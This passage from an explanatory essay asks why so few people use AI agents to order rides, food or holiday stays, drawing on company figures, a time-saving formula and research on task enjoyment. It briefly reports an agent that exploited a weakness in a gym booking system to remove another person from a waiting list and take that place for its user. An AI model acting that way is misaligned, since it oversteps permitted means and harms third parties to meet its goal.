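| DoorDash | "Maybe several hundred" in total | Billions a year |
| Airbnb | "A very non-material number" | Nearly half a million bookings a day |

Agents placed about one in 635,000 Uber orders that week. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) reports the annual figure for DoorDash.

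The best-known of these agents had been out for less than eight weeks by Halloween. Meta launched Muse on 8 September and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Muse reached the top of the US App Store in October, according to TechSpot, so many people were curious about it, but they didn't use it to call a car.

Uber's figure also leaves out some people who wanted an agent's help. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) points out that Uber didn't publish how often people asked an agent for a ride and failed to get one, so a thousand people might have tried. Some assistants can't complete a booking. In ChatGPT, for example, users can plan a trip but then go to Uber's app to book and pay. Uber didn't explain how the four rides were booked.

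All three companies are building their own AI tools and would rather deal with customers directly than through Meta or OpenAI. Uber Eats, for example, lets people upload a photo of a handwritten shopping list and fills their basket from it. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said these baskets were about twice the average size, though people with long lists are the most likely to use such a feature. The companies' interests are a good reason to doubt their explanations of why outside agents have failed, but less of a reason to doubt the counts, which executives gave to investors and could get into trouble for misstating.

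In China, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen took far more orders. The company reported more than 120 million in six days during a promotion around the Lunar New Year in 2026, according to ifanr. But Qwen belongs to the same company as the shopping and payment services it used, and the promotion gave away free orders with an advertised total value of 3 billion yuan. It shows that very large numbers of people will let an AI tool place an order when it works smoothly and the order is free, but nobody has published how many came back to pay full price.

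### When delegation saves time

The American figures could be this low even if few people disliked agents. Khosrowshahi told investors that the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. An agent can save only part of that time, because the customer still has to tell it what she wants and check what it has done.

Suppose a task takes a person *d* minutes to do herself. With an agent, she spends *i* minutes instructing it and *c* minutes checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and when it fails she spends another *r* minutes on repairs. Delegating saves her time, on average, when

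i + c + (1 − p) × r < d

Solving for the chance of success gives

p > 1 − (d − i − c) ÷ r

The table compares a ride with a task that takes an hour, such as finding and comparing quotes for a boiler repair. The 50 seconds is a measurement, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| | Ordering a ride | An hour's task |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it oneself | 50 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Instructing the agent | 15 seconds | 2 minutes |
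| Checking the result | 15 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Repairing a failure | 100 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Chance of success needed | More than 80% | More than 20% |
| Average saving if the agent succeeds 95% of the time | 15 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Average saving if it always succeeds | 20 seconds | 48 minutes |

The agent has to be right four times in five to be worth using for the ride, but only slightly more than one time in five for the longer task. Even a perfect agent would save only 20 seconds on the ride, hardly enough to change anyone's habits. If instructing the agent and checking its work take longer than the task, no level of accuracy is enough. That may already be the case for many rides, since Uber says customers can order about three-quarters of rides with one tap, to a destination the app already knows.

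With the same times for instructing, checking and repairing, an agent would need to succeed only 40 percent of the time to break even on a 90-second food order, and a perfect agent would save a minute. We would expect people to use agents more for food than for rides, and they did, by 500 orders to 4. The sample is tiny, though, and the services differ in other ways. For example, a person ordering a ride is often standing in the street and in a hurry.

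The median also doesn't show that the app is slow for some people. People with poor eyesight, and the many adults who struggle with all but simple computer tasks, may take five minutes to order a ride and could gain a lot by asking an agent for one aloud. But the groups most likely to have this trouble, such as people over 70, are among the least likely to use AI, so the early customers for agents are mostly people who can already order a ride without help.

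An agent can save more time on repeated tasks, because a person only has to instruct it once. If Marta tells an agent to order printer paper whenever the stock runs low, two minutes of instruction could cover years of orders. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, thought outside agents might suit purchases that take a lot of comparing, or needs that customers hadn't yet thought of. In the second case *i* falls to zero, but the agent is guessing what the user needs, and a wrong guess wastes her time on something she didn't ask for.

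#### Mistakes that get through

The formula assumes that checking reveals every failure. Suppose the agent succeeds at the hour-long task 90 percent of the time. If its user catches every failure, she saves 42 minutes on average. If she catches only half, and each failure she misses later takes up ten hours of her time, the average saving drops to 15 minutes. A more serious mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, could easily turn the saving into a loss.

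An AI tool can succeed by the formula while harming other people. TechSpot describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system, removed the person at the top of the waiting list and gave that place to its user.

It can therefore be hard to tell whether people distrust an agent or have just calculated that it wouldn't save them time. A person who says she doesn't trust an agent may mean that *p* is low, that she would have to check everything, or that she fears a mistake she wouldn't notice. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, a company that sells customer service software, told Osmonbekov that shoppers also want to know what an agent will do with their credit card details. A more accurate agent wouldn't relieve that worry. People who have it would probably be reluctant to let an agent pay for anything, while people who care only about time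 would probably use agents for long purchases and not for short ones. Sales figures for each type of purchase would help distinguish the two groups.

#### Why programmers gain sooner

Programmers can often check an agent's work quickly by running automated tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. Suppose the hour-long task again takes 2 minutes for instructions and 60 for repairs if the agent fails. If running the tests takes a programmer 2 minutes, the agent needs to succeed only about 7 percent of the time to save time overall. If a lawyer has to spend 45 minutes reading a draft contract line by line, it has to succeed more than 78 percent of the time, so the same agent could save the programmer time but not the lawyer.

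Tests also let the agent correct itself. When one fails, the agent can read the error and try again while the programmer does something else. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, three attempts would raise the chance to 87.5 percent without taking more of the programmer's time. In practice, an agent that has misunderstood the problem is likely to fail again in the same way, so the gain would be smaller.

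Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Programmers who stop reading the code can miss an untested security flaw. Still, they can check an agent's work much more easily than most people can. This is another reason the builders of agents may misjudge ordinary users, since agents have saved them hours on work that is unusually easy to check.

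Ordinary users have a few tasks like this. If an agent enters a month of Marta's transactions, she can compare the total with the bank's balance in a few seconds. That would catch a missing payment, but not a new van filed under office supplies. Users will probably first delegate tasks that have a check like this, and delegation could spread faster if companies built one in. For example, a shopping agent could show the old and new baskets side by side, so that a customer only has to check what has changed.

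### Tasks people want to keep

When people enjoy a task, handing it to an agent is worth less to them than the time it saves, and can leave them worse off. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave this as the reason hardly anyone books a stay through an agent. He said that 80 percent of travellers like researching their trips, and that "discovering where to go and where to stay is part of the experience".

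Conversely, Marta hates asking customers for money, so she might delegate the reminders even if delegating them took slightly longer than writing them herself.

People may keep doing a task themselves because it is part of who they are. In 2018 Eugina Leung, Gabriele Paolacci and Stefano Puntoni reported six studies of automated products, covering activities such as cooking, driving, fishing and cycling. People who identified strongly with an activity were less keen on features that would do the skilled part for them. The researchers argued that this is because such features make it harder to take credit for the result.

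This kind of resistance doesn't depend on the machine working badly, because a better reel would leave the angler with even less credit for the catch. It also applies to only part of a task, so the same angler may be delighted with an app that forecasts the tides. A company could therefore do better by asking customers which part they are proud of than whether they like automation.

People can also take pride in their work. Most of the Danish workers who thought ChatGPT was useful but didn't use it gave practical reasons, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers in journalism and teaching, where writing is a central skill, resisted it because it made their jobs less enjoyable. Training doesn't address that objection. Employers may still require these workers to use the tool, and may get more work out of them, but the workers would like their jobs less.

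Chesky's explanation suits Airbnb's interests, since the company earns its money from people who browse its listings. He thinks general-purpose agents aren't the best way to plan a trip, yet Airbnb will start to introduce its own agent early in 2027 and eventually wants it to help guests plan the whole trip. The two positions are compatible if travellers enjoy only some of the planning. Few people probably enjoy comparing cancellation policies or checking whether a cottage is really ten minutes from the beach. An agent could do those tasks while travellers still look through the photographs themselves.
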